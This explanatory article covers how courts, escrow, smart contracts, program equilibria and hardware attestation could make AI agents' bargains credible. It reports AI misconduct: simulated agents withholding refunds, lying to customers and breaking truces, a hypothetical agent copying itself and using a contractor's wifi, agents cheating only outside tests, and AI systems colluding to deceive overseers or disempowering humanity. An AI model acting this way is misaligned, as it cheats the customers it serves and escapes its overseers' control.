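# Legal, escrow and smart-contract institutions for binding AI agents to bargains with humans

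## What makes a party keep a bargain

Institutions for binding AI agents to bargains are the legal, financial and technical arrangements that give a human reason to rely on an AI agent's promise. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as paying, signing or sending, with little step-by-step human direction. Some arrangements are centuries old, such as escrow, in which a third party holds money or goods until agreed conditions are met, and courts that enforce contracts. Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold assets and move them by fixed rules, are recent. Others are still mostly proposals, including AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and AI representatives that owe a human the kind of loyalty a lawyer owes a client.

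These arrangements all address the problem that an agent may promise something sincerely, or at least plausibly, and later find that it would gain by breaking the promise. A credible commitment is a promise that the other side has reason to believe, because the one who made it cannot break it or would not gain by doing so. Most of the reasoning about such commitments comes from the economics of dealings between people and firms, and much of it applies to AI agents.

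### The goods game

A law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, set out the difficulty with a small model of a sale, which they call the goods game. A seller owns something worth 1 to her. A buyer values it at 6 and could pay 3. If both perform, each comes away with 3, and the two of them together have 6 where they would otherwise have had 2. But each can also cheat, by keeping the money or keeping the goods. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are these:

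| Outcome | No contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer takes the goods and does not pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Seller takes the money and does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, the buyer does better by not paying, whether or not the seller delivers. If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by not paying and 3 by paying. If the seller does not deliver, the buyer gets 1 by not paying and 0 by paying. The same reasoning applies to the seller, so the seller does not deliver, the buyer does not pay, and each gets 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Parties who expect this outcome will not negotiate.

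A contract lowers the payoff from cheating. A seller who delivers but isn't paid can sue, and the court makes the buyer pay what she owed plus some of the costs of the lawsuit. The buyer now does better by paying, whether the seller delivers (3 instead of 2) or not (2 instead of 1).

The same account applies when a party is not human. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people give an AI system computing time, which they own and it wants, in exchange for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should have the legal right to make such contracts.

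The figure of 2 holds only if the court always finds the breach and always collects. If it succeeds only with probability p, a cheating buyer gets 2 with probability p and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 3p on average. This drops to 3, what the buyer gets by performing, only when p reaches two thirds. If the court succeeds in only half of cases, cheating is worth 3.5 on average, so the buyer no longer has an incentive to perform.

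### When breaking a promise pays

The same arithmetic works for any bargain. A party that cares only about its payoff keeps a promise when

g ≤ p(S + V)

where g is the gain from breach, p is the chance that someone proves the breach and punishes it, S is the sum that the punisher can take, and V is the value of the future dealings that the party loses. In the goods game g is 2 (the step from 3 to 5), S is 3 (the drop from 5 to 2) and V is zero, which gives the two-thirds threshold again.

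Suppose an AI agent has taken a prepayment and would gain 100 by not doing the work. The chance of proof and punishment is 0.8, the other side can recover 50, and the agent stands to lose 40 in later business. The agent's expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.8 × (50 + 40) = 72, which is less than 100, so it breaks the promise. Better detection alone will not fix this, since even certain punishment would cost the agent only 90. Raising S, the amount the other side can recover, from 50 to 85 would raise the expected loss to 100, just enough to remove the gain. A bond does this by having a party deposit a sum in advance and lose it on breach. Reducing the gain from breach would also work. If the customer pays in two halves and the agent must finish the first part of the work before it receives the second, the agent can never gain more than 50 by breaking the promise, which is well below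 the expected loss of 72.

The V term can make a party keep a bargain without any court. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no government enforced contracts. They concluded that the firm must earn more than its costs on every sale, which requires customers to pay slightly more than the competitive price. At a perfectly competitive price, future sales bring no surplus, so V is zero and the firm always cheats. If the firm earns a surplus of 5 a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the future stream is worth 100 today, and the firm will pass up any one-time gain from cheating smaller than 100.

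Their result rests on assumptions that fit an AI agent less well than a shop. It assumes that customers know which firm they are dealing with, that they tell one another at once when a firm cheats, and that the cheater cannot start again in the same trade under a new name. At 5 per cent interest, a high enough price keeps firms honest only if a cheating firm does not expand its output by more than about twenty times what an honest one would sell. Few manufacturers could expand that much, but a company that can start ten thousand copies of an agent overnight perhaps could, and the copies might collect prepayments from many customers before the first complaint appeared.

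Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, has run simulations in which agents were unlikely to be punished for breaking a bargain. In its benchmark, an agent manages a simulated vending machine business for a year and deals with difficult suppliers and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version, Andon Labs told each model to make more money than its rivals and gave it a management address that answered every complaint with the same automated reply. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. It also broke 11 truces with other agents.

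Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same incentives, but the condition predicts the refund behaviour of Opus 5 rather well and that of GPT-5.6 Sol badly. Dispositions evidently matter too, and they shift between versions of what customers might see as one product. In February 2026 Inc. relayed Andon Labs' finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had lied to customers about refunds. Three months later Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no such deception in the newer model, which also earned less. Opus 5, whose behaviour fits the condition, came after both. A simulation with a single instruction to make money is weak evidence about how any of these models would treat real customers. It does suggest that a human should not rely on an agent's good character without some way of checking which agent they are dealing with. Where there is no way to check, it is safer to assume that the agent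 will keep the bargain only if g ≤ p(S + V). Klein and Leffler made the same assumption about people, since the managers in their model place no value on honesty for its own sake.

### Preventing a breach and punishing one

A court can punish the buyer in the goods game for keeping her money, but it leaves her free to do so, and damages come later, if at all. Other arrangements prevent the breach by removing that option. The simplest is to exchange goods and cash at the same moment, though Salib and Goldstein point out that this severely limits what people can agree on. It would not work, for example, for a vaccine that will take a year to develop. Escrow allows for later delivery by taking the buyer's money before the goods arrive, so she can no longer keep both.

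Prevention is attractive for AI agents because it works even on a party with no assets to seize and no reputation to lose. But the parties must agree in advance on what counts as performance, and tie up money while they wait. If they define performance badly, the mechanism still releases the money according to that definition, whereas a judge ruling afterward can at least hear what went wrong.

Under both approaches, a party may observe a breach that it cannot prove to the enforcer, meaning whoever or whatever decides that a bargain was broken and imposes the consequence. Klein and Leffler's example is the taste of a hamburger. Any customer notices a bad one, but proving it to a judge would be hard. Much of what people want from an AI agent is of this kind, such as thorough research or real effort in a negotiation. Careful drafting alone does not solve the problem. Klein, Crawford and Alchian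 (1978), writing on opportunism after the parties have signed, quote the economist Teece's warning that contracts remain risky even when they specify every relevant contingency, because parties do not always honour them.

Using a single p for both losses is a simplification, because losing S depends on what the enforcer can prove, while losing V depends on what customers notice. In the earlier example, if a judge could establish the breach only one time in ten but every customer would see it, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 50 + 40 = 45, nearly all of it from lost business. If an agent promises to delete a confidential file, the customer usually cannot observe a breach any better than the judge can, so both terms shrink.

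### Who the AI party is

"The AI" in a bargain may mean the running agent, its provider (the company that builds or operates the agent and offers it to others), or its principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for). The condition for keeping a bargain applies differently to each.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent from a software company to order stock, and the agent orders goods that nobody pays for. The retailer is the principal. It has a bank account and a reputation in the trade, so S and V are both substantial, unless it is a shell company. The software company, as the provider, probably has far more money, but it may have promised the supplier nothing, and one bad order among millions barely affects its reputation. The running agent has no assets to seize. Under present law, as Salib and Goldstein describe it, AI systems are property and cannot make enforceable contracts,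 and an owner may forbid an agent's bargains, seize the proceeds or break its own promises to the agent.

In ordinary commerce, it may not matter much that a penalty falls on the retailer rather than its agent, since a retailer that pays for its agent's breaches has good reason to supervise the agent or choose a better one. But if the agent pursues a goal the retailer does not share, a fine on the retailer is no loss to the agent. A calculation that shows p(S + V) well above g is then misleading, because it uses the retailer's S and V instead of the agent's. Anyone who relies on a penalty needs to ask who decides whether to perform, who bears the loss from a breach, and how that loss affects the decision.

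### Four questions for every institution

With these ideas in hand, one can put the same questions to a court, an escrow agent, a smart contract or an auditor:

1. What does it check, and when? A check may come before the deal, during performance or after a breach, and it may reach only what someone can prove.
2. Whom must one trust? Every arrangement moves the trust somewhere, to a judge, a holder of funds, a programmer or a supplier of information.
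3. What does it cost, and how fast is it? A lawsuit is useless for a ten-dollar purchase that an agent completes in a second.
4. Does it hold against an agent more capable than the enforcer?

Paying cash for goods at the counter does well on most of these criteria. The buyer and seller check what they receive as they exchange it, they don't have to rely on a third party's honesty, and the exchange costs almost nothing to carry out. When the seller is an agent more capable than the buyer, this arrangement protects the buyer only as far as she can judge what she is getting.

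The fourth question is the hardest because capability affects every part of the condition. A more capable agent may hide the evidence, which lowers p, or move assets out of reach, which lowers S. At the extreme, it may remove the enforcer. Salib and Goldstein consider a contract in which an AI system and a company promise not to harm each other. They conclude that it would be worthless because, if the system broke it by disempowering humanity, no working court would be left to hear the claim. They rely on V instead. In their model, a successful surprise attack yields 5,000 once and ends all trade, while each round of ordinary exchange yields 3. After 1,667 rounds, trade has yielded more than the attack, so both sides do better by continuing to trade, provided that neither knows which round will be the last.

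That total ignores discounting, which matters more than Salib and Goldstein allow when they say it would in general only mean more rounds. If each round is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 and so never reaches 5,000. Trade is the better choice only if the discount per round is below 0.06 per cent. That is around 20 per cent a year for parties who deal daily, which seems achievable, but under 1 per cent a year for parties who deal monthly. An AI system that expects its provider to replace it within months would discount the future far more steeply than that.

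## What AI systems can verify about each other

Because both are software, two AI systems that want to trade could in principle inspect each other before the deal and establish what each will do. A human and an AI system lack this option. Such verification would rule out a breach in advance, without a judge or a bond, so it sets a demanding standard for the institutions that people would use instead. The theory is more than twenty years old and works well as theory, but existing tools establish much less than it requires.

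### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other program and then acts for its player. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives Tennenholtz's example of a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

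In the goods game, where a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest sale but each does better by cheating, the program becomes "perform if and only if your text equals mine". If both submit it, the texts match, the buyer pays, the seller delivers, and each gets 3. If the buyer instead submits a program that never pays, the texts differ, so the seller's program withholds the goods and the buyer gets 1. If she submits one that always pays, she pays for nothing and gets 0. She could get 5 by cheating only if the seller delivered, but the seller's program never delivers when the texts differ, so the most she can get by switching is 1. The same is true for the seller.

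The condition for keeping a promise, g ≤ p(S + V), then holds even if nobody can punish anyone, because the gain from breach, g, is now −2. But the programs must control the payment and the goods, and they must not change after the other side reads them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the approach has problems when a player cannot fully inspect the code or can modify it after inspection. Transparency also does not guarantee a sale. If the seller's program never delivers, the buyer can do no better than a program that never pays, so mutual cheating is still an equilibrium.

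### Relaxing the exact match

A test that requires two agents' source code to match exactly will fail over an extra space or a renamed variable. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that any rewrite defeats the test, even if it behaves identically. Agents from two different companies would never match, even if both would have kept the bargain.

Bárász and colleagues (2014) and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) developed programs that look for a proof instead. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues analyse, the program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will perform when it faces this one. It performs if it finds one and cheats otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, because a sound proof system contains no proof that a cheating program performs.

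Two of these programs can complete a sale with each other even if their texts differ in detail. Each searches for a proof that the other performs, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why this doesn't require an endless series of proofs about proofs. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" for a particular statement, it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both programs perform". If a short enough proof of it exists, both searches succeed and both programs perform, so the statement is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs perform. If the length limit is generous enough, each program finds the proof and the sale goes ahead.

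Whether a program can be exploited depends on what it does when it cannot prove how the other will act. A suspicious program performs only if it can prove that the other will perform, while a trusting program performs unless it can prove that the other will cheat. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about the trusting program by showing that when the two meet, it performs and the suspicious one cheats. The two programs' rules are the same except that "perform" and "cheat" are swapped, so they must act in opposite ways, and no other program can exploit the suspicious one.

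These results concern programs a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues describe the proof search as finite but computationally impractical, so they worked out what the programs would do by proving theorems about them, in about 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to verify a general program written by an adversary. He reports that in a 2013 open tournament where programs received each other's source code, attempts at analysis failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored the opponent's code and played randomly.

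Oesterheld (2019) proposed another approach, in which programs simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes how this avoids an endless loop. With some small probability, the program performs without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action. If the probability is 5 per cent, two such programs go through a chain of about 20 runs on average before one stops. In the goods game, a buyer who submitted a program that never pays would get the goods for nothing one time in twenty, for an average payoff of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, still far below 3. The method scales poorly to more players. With three, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

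### When the other side sees only part

These programs all see the opponent's full text. An agent in a real market would see much less, perhaps only which company built the other agent or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can change what they will do without changing what the other observes, the game becomes the ordinary one, in which the buyer does not pay and the seller does not deliver. Their example is an agent that others can only test from outside, which can behave well on the test inputs and cheat on the rest. Testing deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real deal.

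Partial information about another agent can be enough for cooperation if it bears on that agent's behaviour. In simulations with eight simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity each program could remove. When programs required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating, removing 47 per cent of the uncertainty produced only mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed 7 or 14 per cent of the uncertainty removed, depending on the kind of signal, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and don't apply directly to language models, but the result suggests that a modest improvement in what agents can learn about each other may greatly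 affect whether they cooperate. Such cooperation is not always good for people, because two AI systems that can trust each other can also agree to deceive the human who set one to watch the other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a model of collusion.

### Fingerprints, attestation and logs

There are three practical ways for one agent to learn something about another. The simplest is a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds. A hash function turns the file of weights into a short string, and changing even one weight produces a different string. Two agents can compare strings to learn whether they have the same file. But a provider can publish the fingerprint of one model and answer requests with another.

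Several methods can tie the fingerprint to the answers. *AI Identity* (2026) describes turning a model's internal activity into a signal that shows which model produced a specific output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes replay, in which the checker runs the declared model again on the recorded inputs and compares the results. Cryptographic proofs could do the same without a second run, but they require much more computation. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reports that, at the time, these proofs worked for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made each run 10 to 20 times slower. Sun and colleagues also expected that agents would refuse to reveal their parameters, for commercial or privacy reasons, and would leave the proof to a go-between, who could take bribes to misreport them.

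Remote attestation, a signed statement from computer hardware saying which program it is running, answers the question of what is really running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a version for agents that chat with strangers online. An agent's developer wants to prove that a public safety filter checked a reply, without revealing the agent itself. The steps are these:

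1. The developer loads the filter into a protected area of a processor, and the hardware computes a hash of the filter's code.
2. The developer then loads the private agent, and the filter's code handles everything that goes into and out of it.
3. When the agent replies, the hardware signs a document containing the hash of the code and a hash of the message and reply.
4. The user checks the signature against the hardware platform's public key, computes the code's hash from the published source, and compares both hashes with those in the document.

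Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the check detected every change. Replies took 25 to 38 per cent longer. Signing took about a tenth of a second and checking about 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

The user must trust Amazon, whose cloud hardware signed the documents. The proof covers neither the private agent, which the hardware did not measure, nor the language model behind it, GPT-5.1, which ran on its provider's own servers. The filter caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in the test. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

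*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a design that measures more. Its signed report covers the agent's code, its language models, the user's input and the result. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), Omega agents attach this attested identity to the messages they exchange, so each can check another before working with it. The same survey describes a system in which hardware attests which code is running and a shared log on a blockchain records what the agents did. Such a log can raise p, the chance of proving a breach, because no party can rewrite it unnoticed. However, it does not prevent the breach, and it contains only the actions that someone entered.

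### Knowing the network without knowing what it will do

Even if attestation worked perfectly and each agent knew exactly which network the other was running, neither could be sure how the other would act. Matching text is valuable in Tennenholtz's example because it contains the instruction to perform, but a network's weights contain no such line. Two copies of a network that cheats also have matching fingerprints, and nobody can yet work out from billions of weights what the network will do when a large payment arrives. The same network may also act differently with another prompt or set of tools, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* notes that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools.

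*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that attestation can show that private code ran unaltered, but not that the code is trustworthy. To judge that, the other party must see the code or rely on an audit tied to the code's hash. If it can't see the code, its prediction of how the code will behave depends on the audit.

Attestation is more useful when the program it identifies is short. If a twenty-line program controls the money, and the network can only send it requests, the other side can read those twenty lines instead of trying to predict the network's behavior. This comes close to Tennenholtz's game. The approach works for promises that twenty lines can express, such as releasing a payment when a file with a given hash arrives, but not for a promise to do thorough research.

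Deployed agents do not appear to check one another routinely in any of these ways. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and re-execution, and finds none of them sufficient for agents that reach their model through a provider's online service, as most agents do. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking an agent's model, tools and prompt before it runs, but tests this only in a simulation, and agents that a request reaches later get no further check. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites two proposed standard formats for reporting attestation results, both still drafts in May 2026. The nearest thing to a working example is probably the demonstration by Jin and colleagues, in which an agent on the messaging service Telegram supplies a signed document on request.

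### Language models in games with visible commitments

Experiments can still show how well language models would use such verification if they had it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string.

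That accuracy would be enough for the goods game. Suppose the seller delivers whenever it judges that the buyer's program will pay, and it judges correctly with probability a. A buyer whose program pays gets 3a on average, and a buyer whose program cheats gets 5(1 − a) + a. Paying is better when a exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 88 per cent, the honest buyer gets 2.64 and the cheat gets 1.48. However, the 239 strategies came from a public library, and a cheat would write code meant to mislead.

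Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Only the agents told to deceive used feints with any frequency, and they did not earn much more than their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on how the opponent had behaved. In a simulation where the more successful agents multiplied, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a harder coin-collecting game on a grid, agents that simply maximised their own score displaced both.

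Glass wrote nine short strategies in plain English instead of code and had Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair and decide whether the first player would share a sum or keep it. A strategy of sharing only with those who would share in return came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing earned 48.1, and always keeping the sum earned 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. When two strategies each share only if the other would, it is consistent for both to share or for both to keep, and Glass acknowledges that the judge's preference for sharing decided between these outcomes. The judge also carried out every strategy as written, so no player could deviate from its stated strategy.

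The largest of these experiments compared several ways of sustaining cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play four games in which each player gains by cheating, and told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 100 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
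| None | 7 |
| Reputation among changing partners | 23 to 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that acts for the players by a published plan | 70 |
| A contract with payments that depend on what each player does | 80 |

The mediator resembles a program that everyone can read. The mediator and the contract did best, but the experiment's own software enforced both, so the scores measure how well models use commitments that are certain to be enforced. Reputation, which an agent dealing with strangers would have to rely on, helped least. A model may also misjudge a commitment it has accepted. In *FRP-38*, an earlier test by the blockchain research group Flashbots, GPT-4 agents several times agreed to harvest limits, then broke them and incurred the penalty.

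### What a human lacks

A human can check a signature as well as an agent can. In the Telegram demonstration, any user could ask for the signed document, and checking it takes an ordinary computer a few milliseconds. But the document identifies a program that most people cannot evaluate, so they would have to rely on an auditor or another AI system to explain what it does.

The agent cannot read the person either, because she has no source code to submit and can change her mind without changing anything the agent observes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium without randomisation, a player in this position does whatever suits them best given what the other player does. In the goods game, the buyer always does better by not paying, so an agent selling to her has no reason to deliver. The sale fails even if she can read and understand every line of the agent's program.

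It helps if she pays first. If she has verified that the agent's program delivers once the money arrives, she gets 3 by paying and 1 by not paying, and the agent does not need to know her intentions. If instead the agent must work for a year before she pays, it needs some assurance that she will, which it cannot get by reading its own code. She can offer that assurance by giving up control of the money at the start, either to an escrow agent with written rules or to a program short enough for both sides to read.

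## Contract law, liability and legal status for AI agents

Buyers and sellers usually keep control of their money until payment is due, and rely on the courts if a deal goes wrong. Suppose a café owner pays for 200 chairs on a furniture company's website, where an AI sales agent promises delivery by 1 May and a full refund if they are late. The chairs arrive in June, and the company refuses the refund. To get her money back, the café owner must show that the promise is legally binding and on whom, prove what the agent promised, and collect from someone who can pay.

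### Whether the promise counts

A contract traditionally needs two parties who intend to agree, and no court treats a program as having intentions of its own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, addresses this by allowing a program to form a contract with a person or another program, even if no human reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

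The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) has force only where a legislature enacts it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional article makes an exception when the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known this. If the sales agent had offered the chairs at a dollar each, the company could probably refuse to deliver. It would have a much weaker case for refusing to honor a refund promise of a kind that many shops make.

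What each side knew is harder to establish when programs deal with each other. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case in Singapore's Court of Appeal, concerned a trading program that sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades. Because programs have no knowledge of their own, the majority asked what the programmer had known and expected when he wrote the code. They found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so the exchange had broken its contract by reversing the trades. One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw the price would have recognised an error.

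The majority's approach suits a program with a fallback price that someone typed in, as B2C2's programmer had, but nobody types in a language model's individual offers. A court would have to look at what the company knew when it wrote the agent's instructions, or perhaps at what it learned from earlier complaints. The American uniform act's drafters foresaw autonomous programs and left it to the courts to adapt the law to them.

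### Whom it binds

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body, rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

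The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had relied on what the chatbot told him. The café owner could use the same argument if a court found that the refund promise was not part of her contract. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and nobody doubted whose chatbot it was, since it was on the airline's website.

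Liability is harder to assign when an agent works unsupervised. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder has AI agents research the market, build a prototype and write the pitch to investors, with no human oversight. If the pitch contains a fraudulent forecast, investors cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. Kolt notes that it would also be difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. Fraud generally requires knowing that a statement is false or being indifferent to whether it is true, and a founder who never read the forecast may only have been careless.

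### What she can prove

The café owner may have a screenshot of the conversation, while the company has the full log and can change its terms page at any time. If her own agent placed the order, nobody on her side read the terms. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* reports that the companies behind a new standard for agents' contracts believe a deal between two agents typically lacks verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear path to recourse.

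The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, launched a standard called the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger and other partners (*AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the association's introduction to the protocol, describes its aim as making legal terms discoverable, verifiable and connected to agents' transactions. Its makers thought it necessary because the payment systems built for agents transfer money but do not tie a payment to any terms, according to a comparison on the protocol's website.

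Under Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a seller publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file has one required field and points to the seller's legal terms, so a buyer's agent can find them before paying. The protocol then computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms and binds it to the payment, as National Law Review explains. The parties can also name the law that governs the deal and how they prefer to settle disputes.

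The record establishes which terms applied to the payment. It does not settle whether they are enforceable, and a fingerprint of the terms cannot show when the chairs arrived. The sales agent promised the refund in conversation, but sellers' standard terms often include a clause overriding anything said elsewhere. If the published terms omit the refund, the record could help the furniture company by proving the omission.

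### What she can collect

Moffatt got his decision in February 2024, fifteen months after he bought his tickets, from a tribunal designed to be quick. An agent can make a great many deals in that time. If it wrongly keeps $10 from each of 50,000 customers, its principal gains $500,000, and no customer would go to court over $10. Customers can sometimes bring a group claim instead, but many American consumer contracts rule this out. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an advisory part of the standard, acknowledges that resolving disputes afterwards is uneconomic for large numbers of small deals. It suggests that trusted software could compare what was promised with what was delivered, before or around settlement. It also lists escrow and arbitration, but prescribes none of the three.

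The terms of the agent's provider usually cap its liability to customers. OpenAI's terms of use from late 2024 limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. A customer on a $20 monthly plan whose agent made a $5,000 mistake could therefore recover at most $240, unless a court set the cap aside. The café owner never agreed to the provider's terms, so the cap does not bind her. But she also has no contract with the provider, so she would have to prove that it committed some wrong other than breach of contract.

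### Agents that nobody can trace or count

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which it is unclear whom to sue. A man lets Claude improve his home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service based on another company's model and send out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the instance of Claude that approved the connection.

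Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs to identify agents in two ways. "Thin" identity links each action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity groups AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that penalties fall on the system that misbehaved. They think thin identity alone is insufficient because the human may be dead, abroad, insolvent or impossible to find, and even a careful owner cannot foresee or monitor every decision an agent makes. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Walmart, it could not deter the employee, who is the person best placed to prevent the crime.

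Even thin identity will meet resistance, because everyone who uses agents risks liability and so has some reason to keep them hard to trace. There is also no common system yet for identifying agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure and note that no central authority governs agents on the open internet.

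Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other systems. Any act without the certificate has no legal effect on the company. If the furniture seller were an A-corp, the café owner's software could check the certificate before she paid, and she would know whom to sue.

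That provides thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop because AI managers need money and computing power to pursue any goal. The managers would therefore share control only with systems whose goals they share, and companies that chose badly would run out of resources. This prediction concerns a market that does not exist, and it requires the managers to judge which other systems share their goals, but no existing tool can reliably establish what a neural network will do.

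Companies run by software may be created without these safeguards. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2021) cites law professor Shawn Bayern's 2014 demonstration that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create companies run entirely by AI agents, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). LoPucki wanted governments to ban such businesses, expecting them to be useful mostly for crime and to settle wherever regulation was weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can impose rules through things the companies cannot do without, such as access to American markets and computing power.

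An A-corp could also shield the people behind it from liability. A firm might put its riskiest agent in an A-corp with only a few thousand dollars, leaving customers to sue the A-corp instead of the firm. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the human owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For other harm, a customer could collect only what the A-corp owned, which might be very little unless the law also required it to hold capital or insurance.

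In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan considers legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. She argues that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent acts without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for it. Her objection partly applies to A-corps, because a court can find their owners but may learn little by questioning them about decisions that only the AI manager made.

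### Giving the AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to hold rights themselves. An AI system that owns nothing and cannot trade on its own account has nothing to lose in court or in later business, so it gains by breaking any promise that is even slightly inconvenient to keep. Threatening to punish it adds little, because a system whose goals differ from its company's already expects the company to shut it down or retrain it.

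Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that corporations already have. The right to make contracts would let an AI system exchange enforceable promises. The right to own property would let it keep what it earned, and would let courts fine it in proportion to the size of a breach. The right to sue in tort would let it claim compensation from people who deliberately damaged it. Without that protection, they argue, people's offers to it would look more like threats than bargains.

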